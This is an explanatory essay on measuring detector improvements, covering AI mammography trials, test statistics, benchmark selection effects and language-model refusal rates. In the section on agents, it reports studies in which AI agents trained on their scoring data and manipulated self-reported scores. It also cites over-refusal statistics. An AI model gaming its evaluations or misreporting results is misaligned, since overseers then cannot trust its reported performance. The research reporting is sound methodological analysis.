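| Detector under test | Measured hit rate | Measured false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, if its errors are unrelated to B's | 56% | 9.8% |
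| A, if it makes the same errors as B | 100% | 0% |
| A perfect detector | 78% | 7.3% |

A copy of B gets a perfect score, while a detector that is always right appears to miss more than a fifth of the positives. A developer could therefore raise A's measured hit rate by training it on B's verdicts, without making A any better. ROUGE similarly inflated the scores of hallucination detectors that tracked answer length, because it tended to mark long answers as wrong.

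A detector's measured improvement can depend on who found the positives. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one AI product for reading mammograms, using past Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, which are found between screenings, the figure was 44.5% for the newer version and 45.0% for the older one.

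So the newer version agreed more often with the radiologists but was no better at detecting cancers that screening had missed. This doesn't prove that it had copied the radiologists' mistakes, since some interval cancers leave no visible trace on the earlier image. But an evaluator whose labels covered just the cancers found at screening would have seen only the improvement.

### Software that marked suspicious spots

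In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas of a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied its effect using data from 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. They counted a woman as positive if she was diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of the mammogram.

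With the software, radiologists recalled 32% more women for further tests and 20% more women had a biopsy, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). NEJM Clinician reports that at the seven facilities, the false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8% and precision fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. The hit rate also rose, but by no more than chance could explain, and overall accuracy across all 43 facilities was significantly lower with the software, as Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* reports. Fenton's team estimated that radiologists recalled 156 healthy women for every extra woman whose cancer the software helped to find.

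A laboratory test suggests that the software mainly made radiologists more willing to recall women. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that earlier readers had judged clear, including 31 from women with interval cancers. With the software, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of those 31 cases, up from 32.2%. They also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. By the usual formulas, d' was about 0.5 with and without the software, while c fell from 0.71 without it to 0.45 with it.

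In contrast, AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that radiologists in a study by Gromet found more cancers with the software, with only a small rise in recalls. But Fenton's group later repeated its analysis on 1.6 million mammograms from seven states. Specificity and precision were again lower with the software, and the hit rate for invasive cancer was about the same, according to Yee (2011) in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*.

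### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on the newer systems comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in southwest Sweden that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

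Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the cancers found and the false alarms. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

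| | AI group | Standard group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Precision of recalls | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 83 more recalls than the standard group and 76 more detected cancers. This pattern is very different from the one with the older software, and a lower threshold is unlikely to explain it. Taking the hit rates at face value and assuming bell curves of equal width, standard reading would have had to wrongly recall about 1,300 women, instead of 765, to reach a hit rate of 80.5%. A ceiling effect doesn't explain the steady false-alarm rate either. Women without cancer made up most of the recalls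 in both groups, so there were plenty of borderline negatives.

The method did involve moving thresholds, but in two directions. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) wanted radiologists to know the risk scores and expected them to recall women more readily when the score was high and less readily when it was low. In their analysis of the first 80,000 women, 7% of the mammograms in the AI group had a score of 10, and these contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found in that group. Lowering the threshold for those women and raising it for the others uses new information about who is likely to have cancer, so it can improve discrimination, which lowering the threshold for everyone can't do.

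### Cancers that would never have surfaced

The extra cancers are strong evidence that the AI group's screening found more disease, but weaker evidence that it found more of the disease that matters, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one of these is overdiagnosis, and the woman may have surgery or other treatment she didn't need. Voss (2023) points out that clinicians can't tell which patients were overdiagnosed, because they can't know how a cancer would have developed without screening.

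Overdiagnosis, the detection of harmless cancers, makes a case's label depend on whether the detector flags it. If radiologists recall a woman with a harmless cancer, a biopsy confirms it and the recall counts as a hit. If they don't recall her, the cancer is never found and she is counted as correctly cleared. Flagging such cases can therefore only improve the measured hit rate.

The trial's own figures show how much this could matter. The interval cancer rates correspond to 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, and the hit rates are:

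AI group: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

standard group: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the AI hadn't prevented a single interval cancer, the hit rate in the AI group would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%. Overdiagnosis alone could therefore account for 4.6 points of the 6.7-point rise in the hit rate.

The types of cancer found give some idea of whether this happened. Lång and colleagues were concerned about in situ cancers, which haven't yet invaded the surrounding tissue and in some cases never will. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group had 60 in situ cancers and the standard group had 38, a difference that made up more than half of the extra cancers. The older software had raised the same concern. Lång and colleagues cite Fenton's finding that in situ cancers rose by 34% after facilities adopted it, a rise of borderline significance,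 with no matching rise in invasive cancers.

The full results were more reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive. Each group had three cases of the lowest-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the main type of in situ cancer. An expert panel concluded in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the extra cancers suggest a benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade, and the number of tumours larger than 20 millimetres was about the same in both groups (44 and 48). Screening would find more small, low-grade tumours whether it was catching dangerous cancers early or turning up harmless ones.

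### What interval cancers add

An interval cancer is usually found because a woman notices symptoms, so its label doesn't depend on whether the software flagged her mammogram. It is also clinically significant. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers that were due to surface before the next screening. Each of these that radiologists find early should therefore reduce the number of interval cancers by one, while finding harmless cancers doesn't change that number.

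*Considerations for Evaluating the Introduction of New Cancer Screening Technology* (2022) turns this into a rule for judging new methods. If a new method finds more cancers at screening and interval cancers fall, at least some of the extra cancers were important. If interval cancers don't fall, the extra ones may be overdiagnosed or grow so slowly that the old method would have found them later without harm.

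In MASAI, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers than the standard group (82 compared with 93), but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. The difference was larger among the more dangerous types, such as cancers over 20 millimetres (38 compared with 48), but chance could still explain all of it.

Even a good detector would struggle to produce a large fall in interval cancers. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 of the women, they saw no abnormality, even knowing that cancer had followed. If the same share applied in Sweden, radiologists could have spotted only about 29 of the standard group's 93 interval cancers, and a reduction of 11 would be a sizeable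 part of that. AI may notice signs that people can't see, so it might catch more than 29.

The AI group had 76 more cancers at screening and 11 fewer afterwards, a surplus of 65. Some of these would probably have appeared at the next screening or years later, some may be overdiagnosed, and some may reflect chance differences between the groups. Later rounds could help to separate these explanations. If both groups then had the same kind of screening, early detection would mean fewer cancers in the AI group in those rounds, while a surplus that never shrank would suggest overdiagnosis.

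### How far the Swedish results go

MASAI is good evidence that AI let its radiologists do 44% fewer readings while finding more cancers and raising about as many false alarms. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers (a non-inferiority test), and it did. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, a change in the population or in medical practice can't easily explain the difference, as it could if clinics were compared before and after adopting the software.

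The AI group's screening probably also discriminates better between women with and without cancer, if any cancer counts as a positive. It is less certain that it does so for cancers that would have harmed the patient, and the trial has not shown that fewer women die of breast cancer or that fewer have advanced cancer at the next screening. The trial tested the risk scores, the marks on the images and the way radiologists divided up the work all together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

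The results may not carry over to other clinics. All the mammograms came from one make of machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced and recalled few women by international standards. Hernström and colleagues mention two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, that used AI in different ways and found only 4 to 5% more cancers than double reading without it. The results within MASAI also differed by age, with a higher false-alarm rate in the AI group among women aged 60 and over.

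The software keeps changing. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run updated versions on them and compare the results with the recorded outcomes. That would be much quicker than another trial, but the records contain biopsy results only for women who were investigated. If a new version flags a cancer that radiologists missed in 2021 and that hasn't been diagnosed since, its flag will count as a false alarm.

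## How much data does the claim need, and what does picking the best version do to it?

The MASAI trial ruled out a large rise in interval cancers but couldn't show a fall. A developer who claims that a new filter catches more harmful requests without flagging more harmless ones has to show that the first rate rose and that the second did not meaningfully change. These need different tests, and showing that a rate did not change usually takes far more data.

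### Two claims and two tests

For the hit rate, the developer needs a superiority test to check whether a gain this large would be surprising if the true rates were equal. For the false-alarm rate, the developer needs a non-inferiority test. Before seeing any results, the developer sets a margin, which is the largest rise that users would accept. The new version passes if the confidence interval for the rise lies entirely below the margin.

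If an ordinary significance test finds no difference in false alarms, that doesn't show the rate is unchanged. Suppose the old version flags 2 of 200 harmless requests and the new version flags 6 of another 200. The measured rate has tripled, but the p-value is about 0.28, so the difference is "not significant". The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 4.7, so the new version could be much worse. With less data, an ordinary test is more likely to find no difference, while a non-inferiority test is harder to pass because the interval is wider.

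The margin should reflect what users would give up for the extra hits. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a 15-point gain in the hit rate catches 15 more of them, and a half-point rise in the false-alarm rate flags about 50 more harmless ones. A developer who sets the margin at half a point therefore accepts up to about three extra false alarms for each extra hit.

Both tests have to pass, because a lower threshold could explain more hits, and a steady false alarm rate isn't an improvement by itself. The developer doesn't need a stricter significance level for running two tests. If the combined claim is false, at least one half of it is false, and the test for that half has at most a 5% chance of passing by mistake. Requiring both tests to pass does reduce power, the chance of confirming a real improvement. If each test has 80% power and they use separate cases, both will pass only 64%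 of the time.

### Counting harmless cases

A detector can raise no false alarms in a test and still raise many in use. A filter that flags 0.6% of harmless requests has a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 500, since 0.994^500 is about 0.05. So 500 clean results don't rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, which would mean 6,000 false alarms a day on a service that handles a million harmless requests daily. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate after a clean test, at 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number of cases.

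The sample size for a non-inferiority test, when each version gets its own random cases and the true rates are equal, is approximately:

cases per version = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × rate × (1 − rate) / margin²

The 1.645 comes from a one-sided 5% significance level and the 0.842 from 80% power.

| False-alarm rate | Margin | Harmless cases per version |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 1 point | 7,700 |
| 1% | 1 point | 1,200 |
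| 1% | 0.5 points | 4,900 |
| 1% | 0.25 points | 19,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 49,400 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. Gains in the hit rate often take far fewer cases to establish. At the same significance level and power, detecting a rise from 69.1% to 84.1% takes about 95 harmful requests per version, and detecting a rise from 80% to 85% takes about 710. A developer who wants an 80% chance of passing both tests needs about 89% power in each, which raises the number of harmless cases from 4,900 to about 6,600.

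These figures assume that every case is independent. If a developer writes 20 harmless requests and has a language model rephrase each one 25 times, the test contains 500 requests, but the filter may treat all versions of a request alike. In that case, a test with no false alarms provides only 20 independent observations, and the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 14%, not 0.6%.

### Running both versions on the same cases

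Testing both versions on the same requests usually reduces the number of cases needed. McNemar's test uses only the cases on which the two versions disagree. If they are equally good, a disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. For harmful requests, the statistic is:

(newly caught − newly missed)² / (newly caught + newly missed)

Suppose the old version catches 160 of 200 harmful requests and the new one catches 170. McNemar's test compares the number of requests that only the new version catches with the number that only the old one catches. It squares the difference between these counts and divides by their sum, and a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If only the new version catches 14 requests and only the old one catches 4, the result is 100 / 18, or 5.6. If the counts are 40 and 30, the result is 100 / 70, or 1.4, and chance could easily explain the gain.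 The hit rates are 80% and 85% in both cases, so readers also need the two counts to judge the gain.

The developer should run this comparison separately on positives and negatives. Pooling them tests overall accuracy, so if just lowering the threshold catches 45 more harmful requests and flags 20 more harmless ones, the pooled test will show a significant improvement.

For harmless requests, McNemar's test has the same limitation as any other test for a difference, because failing to find one doesn't establish non-inferiority. The same counts do provide a confidence interval, however:

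rise = (newly flagged − no longer flagged) / cases

standard error = √[newly flagged + no longer flagged − (newly flagged − no longer flagged)² / cases] / cases

Suppose two versions each flag 50 of the same 5,000 harmless requests, but each flags 15 that the other doesn't. The estimated rise in the false-positive rate is zero, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.18 points. With separate samples and the same rates, the limit would have been 0.33 points. At this level of disagreement, 0.6% of harmless requests, about 1,500 shared cases would be enough to rule out a half-point rise, compared with 4,900 per version for separate samples. The 1,500 figure is rough because a sample of that size would contain only about nine disagreements.

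DeLong's test compares two AUCs measured on the same cases. For each positive, it takes the share of negatives that score lower, and for each negative, the share of positives that score higher. The old and new versions each give every case such a share, and the test uses the difference between them:

standard error² = variance of positives' differences / positives + variance of negatives' differences / negatives

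Dividing the gain in AUC by its standard error gives a z value, which is significant at the 5% level if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96. When the same cases are hard for both versions, the differences vary little and the test can detect a small gain. A significant result still applies to the whole area under the curve, including the part at false-alarm rates at which nobody would run the detector.

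### The luckiest of twenty

This arithmetic assumes that the developer tested one new version. Suppose a team trains twenty, each with a true hit rate of 80%, and tests them all on 200 harmful requests. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version will score about 85%. If the team compares each version with the known 80% at a one-sided 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly better.

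The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 1.6 points for two to 7 for a hundred. A larger test shrinks it. With 2,000 harmful requests, the excess for twenty versions is less than 2 points. It also shrinks when the versions make the same mistakes, because a test that happens to be easy for one is then easy for the others. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the 5-point excess halves.

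Suppose the team wants more hits without extra false alarms, so it discards any version that flagged more harmless requests than average and picks the one with the most hits from the rest. About ten versions remain, and the winner's measured hit rate is still more than 4 points too high on average. Discarding versions barely reduces this inflation because luck on harmful requests is independent of luck on harmless ones. Although all twenty versions are equally good, the team can truthfully report more hits at an unchanged false-alarm rate, which looks like better discrimination.

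Picking the best version is more misleading if the versions also differ in their thresholds and the team keeps every version whose false alarms "did not change significantly". Lowering the original filter's threshold from 1.5 to 1.28 raises the hit rate from 69% to 76% and the false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 10%. With 200 harmless requests per version, an ordinary significance test misses this rise in false alarms nearly four times in five. Picking the version with the most hits then favours those with a lower threshold whose extra false alarms happened not to show up in the test. If one of them records 80% hits and 7.5% false alarms, its d' appears to be 2.3, but its true value is still 2.

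### A threshold chosen on the test

Choosing a threshold also means picking among versions, one for each possible cut-off. Suppose the developer wants a false-alarm rate of 1% and has 200 harmless test requests. The developer lowers the threshold until it is just above the third-highest harmless score, where it flags two requests, or 1%. But on average, 3/201 of all harmless requests score above the third-highest of 200, so the true false-alarm rate averages about 1.5%. A threshold just above the highest harmless score gives a measured rate of zero, but the true rate averages about 0.5%.

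Tuning the threshold on the test also raises the measured catch rate. At a true false-alarm rate of 1%, the original filter catches 37% of harmful requests. With the threshold tuned on the test, it catches about 41% on average, and the reported false-alarm rate is still 1%. If the old version's threshold came from other data, the new version would seem to have gained four points even if the two versions produce identical scores.

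### AUCs just above round numbers

Published results show signs of selection. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) examines 306,888 AUC values, including confidence limits, found by searching more than 19 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. Textbooks and papers often call an AUC "acceptable" above 0.7, "excellent" above 0.8 and "outstanding" above 0.9, although these cut-offs have no scientific basis. Nothing about patients or diseases should make AUCs cluster there, but White and colleagues found too many values just above each cut-off and too few just below.

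White and colleagues suspect that researchers reanalyse their data until the AUC passes a cut-off, or fit many models and report the best. Their examples include choosing a favourable random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), removing patients who are hard to classify and trying hundreds of combinations of predictors. Journals that prefer high scores could produce part of the pattern. But White and colleagues also found a jump above 0.8 in *PLOS ONE*, which says it doesn't select papers for novelty or impact. Researchers may still choose not to submit weak results.

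The clustering involves thousands of results, so it is strong evidence that selection is common. We can infer little from it about how much selection inflates a typical AUC, because moving results from 0.79 to 0.80 is enough to create the clustering.

### Why years of test reuse did less harm than expected

Machine-learning researchers have reused some test sets for years, and each team can see what worked for earlier teams. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that this adaptive reuse is riskier in principle than scoring many finished models at once. A developer could submit 100 sets of random verdicts on a balanced test of 1,000 cases, reverse every set that scored below 50%, and take a majority vote for each case. The vote would be right on about 60% of the test cases and 50% of any others. According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), the gain from such an attack grows with the square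 root of the ratio of submissions to test cases.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether ordinary research had done something similar. They built new tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance can't explain drops this large, since 10,000 images are enough to measure accuracy to within about a point.

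The pattern of the drops is evidence against overfitting to the old tests. If later models had led because they were tuned to particular images, their lead should have shrunk on new ones, but it grew. On the old CIFAR-10 test, the best model scored 98.4% and VGG, an older model, scored 93.0%. On the new test they scored 95.5% and 84.9%, so the lead grew from 5.4 points to 10.6. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of the new candidate images, they almost exactly recovered the old ImageNet scores. Models that did better on the old tests still did better on the new ones, even though the absolute scores fell.

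*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) used cleaner data from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random, shows contestants their score on the public part throughout the contest, and decides the winner on the private part. Across 120 competitions, the paper found little overfitting from reusing test data, although *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had cited these contests as clear evidence of it. Even among the highest-scoring entries, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

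The exceptions mostly had very small tests or splits that weren't random. One public test contained only 90 cases. Another competition had about 4,000 test cases, but they were brain recordings from just seven people, so the effective sample was much smaller.

A detector's developer can't assume the same protection. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that a test is harder to overfit when it has many possible answers, and ImageNet has 1,000 while a detector has two. Kaggle's results are more relevant because they include two-class problems, such as telling dogs from cats. But many of its tests had thousands of cases, while a safety test may have only a few hundred harmful requests. Contestants also had a reason to avoid overfitting, since they knew a hidden test would decide the prize, but a developer who publishes the visible score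 has no such reason.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models. For each of eight model designs on each task, they tried 30 random combinations of training settings, then compared the combination that did best on the test with the one that did best on separate validation data. They repeated this 30 times with new splits of the data.

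| Task | Average gain from choosing on the test | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1–0.2 points | 48% |
| MNIST-1D, a small artificial set | 0.7–1.6 points | 41% |
| MRPC, recognizing paraphrases | 1.0–1.6 points | 13% |

When there was no gain, the same settings had nearly always won on both sets of data. The ranking of the eight designs hardly changed, as long as the researchers tuned all of them on the test. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise found no such loss in about 60% of tuning runs.

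These gains are much smaller than the 5 points in the twenty-filter example, because the models shared many of their mistakes and some of the tests were large. They still matter if the claimed improvement is only a point or two, particularly when only the new version was tuned on the test. Fregonara and colleagues also note that random search doesn't learn from earlier scores, so methods that do learn from them might overfit more.

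### Leaderboards with hidden entries

Selection is hardest to correct for when outsiders don't know how many versions were tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers, let some companies test several models privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

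Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to see how much scores could differ by luck alone. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored in between. The uncertainty on each score was about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a company could have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, which would be a legitimate reason to choose the better version.

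The paper's estimate of how much extra entries raise a score is unclear, since it gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. Many of the researchers also work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Neither point affects the result for the identical models.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many hidden versions a company could have tested before its published lead stopped being statistically significant. The answer depends on how similar the versions' scores are. In their scenarios, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also examine 394 pairs of adjacent models on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of these pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant even if each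 company had tested only one version.

They warn against judging similarity by how often versions agree overall. One family of models had a correlation of 0.90 across all test questions, but only 0.46 in the score used for ranking, because the smaller of two equally weighted tests supplied most of the random variation. The same could happen with detectors. Twenty filters might agree on nearly all of 10,000 harmless requests but differ widely by chance on the 200 harmful ones that determine the hit rate.

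### Agents told to raise a number

AI agents can now propose, train and score many versions of a model without human help, which makes large-scale selection easy. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested Claude-based agents on eight tasks for up to several hundred rounds. When the agents could see only the score of each attempt, their gains carried over to data they had never queried.

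The result changed when Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score no matter what. In several tasks, the researchers also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or adding wrong labels. Some agents then trained on the examples used to score them. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data.

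Other studies suggest that overfitting can happen under less extreme conditions. *AIRA_2* (2026) attributes gaps between validation and test results to agents manipulating their self-reported scores, lucky splits of the data, and the use of one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the winner. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), an automatic method called GEPA improved an agent's results on one set of tasks, but on new tasks the changes helped only a little or made results worse.

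It is safest to keep the final test out of the agent's reach. In the first study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which used recordings of Quran recitation, the failure report shown to the agents revealed the expected answers. For the second study, the experimenters removed those answers, split the material by recording, and scored each final program themselves on 107 sealed items. They also wrote down their predictions before the runs.

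### Rationed feedback and sealed tests

If developers have to query a test repeatedly, they can limit what each query reveals. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" in 2015. A program compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden cases. If they differ by more than a set amount, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times before the developer needs new data.

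Bertran and colleagues used a stricter scheme, in which the agent learns only whether each attempt beat the previous best. Suppose it makes 50 attempts and sets a new best seven times, counting the first attempt. About 14 million sequences of answers fit this description, so at most 14 million different models could have been the seventh winner. With 5,000 validation cases, it is unlikely that any of their scores would be off by more than 4.7 points. In practice, scores were off by less than 2 points, and the agents did as well as those that saw full scores. A detector's developer could use the same scheme, scoring each attempt by its hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

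The simplest remedy is a fresh test set that nobody opens until the team has chosen one version and fixed its threshold, its margin and the statistical tests. It then doesn't matter how many versions the team tried, because any lucky scores came from other cases. The sealed cases should come from real use so that they don't repeat shortcuts from the old test.

A sealed test works this way only once. If a version fails and the team tests another on the same set, the team is now using the set to select a version. With three versions that are no better than the old one, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% level is up to 14%. The team should therefore either collect new cases or tighten the significance level to account for every attempt.

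## Have language-model safeguards become better at telling harmful from harmless requests?

Some newer models separate harmful from harmless requests better than their predecessors on the same tests. Other reported gains mostly reflect a greater readiness to refuse, or come from tests on which one error rate could barely change. Developers can also train on the public tests.

Developers train most language models to refuse harmful requests, and some also run a separate classifier that blocks requests or answers. A hit is refusing or blocking a harmful request, and a false alarm (over-refusal) is doing the same to a harmless one.

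Much of the evidence comes from three public tests. XSTest has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Many of the safe requests contain alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, plus 655 harmful ones. HarmBench has only harmful requests.

### What a system prompt changes

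Operators can give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before any user writes to it. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested whether these instructions help 13 models recognize harmful requests or only make them refuse more readily.

Each of the 72 prompts gave the model one of eight priorities, with three levels of clarity for each priority and three wordings for each level. The priorities were to answer directly where possible, refuse unsafe requests, ask about unclear requests, rely on evidence, put higher-priority instructions first, distrust instructions in outside text, offer safe help, and process harmful text without obeying it. A vague prompt only named the priority, an explicit one also said when it applied, and the fullest also said what to do in doubtful cases.

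Ten open-weight models answered the same 850 requests under every prompt: 400 harmful ones from HarmBench and all 450 from XSTest. Three commercial models answered a much smaller set. The table shows averages over all 13 models, with the hit and false-alarm rates that those values of d' and c imply:

| Clarity of prompt | d' | c | Implied hit rate | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
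| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 | 75.0% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 | 77.0% | 5.4% |
| Explicit, with a rule for doubtful cases | 2.41 | 0.363 | 80.0% | 5.8% |

Clearer instructions produced a five-point gain on harmful requests, but d' barely moved, so nearly all of the gain came from a lower threshold. An operator who looked only at harmful requests would miss this.

The kind of prompt mattered more than its clarity. Average c was 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it was higher with the answering prompts in all 13 models. Some kinds of prompt also differed in d', from 2.25 for prompts about evidence to 2.46 for prompts about answering, but the direction of the difference varied from model to model.

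Gupta and Tanwisuth measured each factor's influence by partial eta squared, the share of the variation that the factor explains once the other factors are set aside:

| Factor | Share explained in d' | Share explained in c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 91% | 94% |
| Kind of prompt | 8% | 29% |
| Clarity of prompt | 1% | 19% |

Changing the model can therefore change discrimination a great deal, while changing the prompt mostly changes how often the model refuses.

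### How far the prompt result holds

These values of d' and c assume that the scores of harmful and harmless requests have equal spread. This assumption matters little for the effect of clarity because the shift is small. Lowering the threshold enough to raise false alarms from 4.6% to 5.8% would add 2.9 points of hits if the slope of the ROC curve (on z scales) were 0.8, and 4.9 points if it were 1.4. The actual gain was 5.0 points, so for slopes in this range, better discrimination accounts for at most about two points.

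The effect of clarity on d' was not statistically significant. The rise in d' from the vague to the fullest prompts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.11, calculated from the published statistics. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, at least on these requests.

The evidence for the commercial models is much weaker, because the refusal analysis tested each one on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests. All 13 models shared just 20 safe requests and 8 unsafe ones. A model that refused all eight could still have a true hit rate as low as 69%, and repeating the same eight requests under 72 prompts doesn't solve this. The published d' is 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5, but there are too few requests to establish that order.

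Another weakness is that two-thirds of the harmful requests came from HarmBench, while all the harmless ones came from XSTest. A model could score well partly by responding to differences in style between the two collections. Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on the 28 shared requests, which all came from XSTest. The kind of prompt explained 6% of the variation in d' and 22% of the variation in c, while clarity explained 1% of the variation in d' and 10% in c. This suggests that the main pattern doesn't depend on mixing the sources, but the evidence comes from only 28 requests.

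The definition of a hit causes more trouble, because only an outright refusal counted. A response that withheld dangerous details and offered a safe alternative counted as a miss. Suppose a model flatly refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, gives safe help on 35 and gives harmful help on 5, for a hit rate of 60%. If a new prompt makes it flatly refuse 25 of the 35 requests it used to answer safely, its hit rate rises to 85%, but it gives harmful help just as often. With false alarms steady at 5%, d' would rise from 1.9 to 2.7.

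Commercial models often give this kind of answer. One person labelled 105 responses from these models and classed 27 as safe help. The automatic judge, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the same label to only 5 of those 27 and labelled most of the rest as compliance. It did better on refusals, matching 18 of the person's 21. Llama-3.1-8B was also one of the 13 models tested.

Counting partial refusals differently can even reverse a ranking of models. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then compared the predictions with what they did. When partial refusals counted as refusals, GPT-5.2 predicted correctly 88.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2 fell to 56.8%, while Llama barely changed, at 79.7%, because it rarely refuses in part.

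### Newer models on the same requests

Comparing models that answered the same requests gives better evidence of progress. Among the ten open-weight models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested on all 850 requests, d' was 1.82 for Qwen-2-7B, 2.35 for Qwen-2.5-72B and 2.94 for Qwen-3.6-35B. Size alone can't explain this, because Qwen-3.6-35B is the newest of the three but about half the size of Qwen-2.5-72B. The two Gemma 4 models, also recent, scored 2.82 and 3.02. A threshold shift can't easily account for gaps this wide, but developers of the newer models could have trained on XSTest and HarmBench, which have been public since at least 2024.

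In a second comparison, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on XSTest, OR-Bench and two tests of how models treat demographic groups. One of these two, ToxiGen, has about 125,000 benign and 126,000 toxic prompts. A language model judged every response. A response counted as harmful compliance only if it contained unsafe content, so safe help with a harmful request was not an error.

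Their results for two families of small models are:

| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, ToxiGen | Harmful compliance, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.85% | 4.30% | 3.24% | 0.02% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% | 2.67% | 0.02% |
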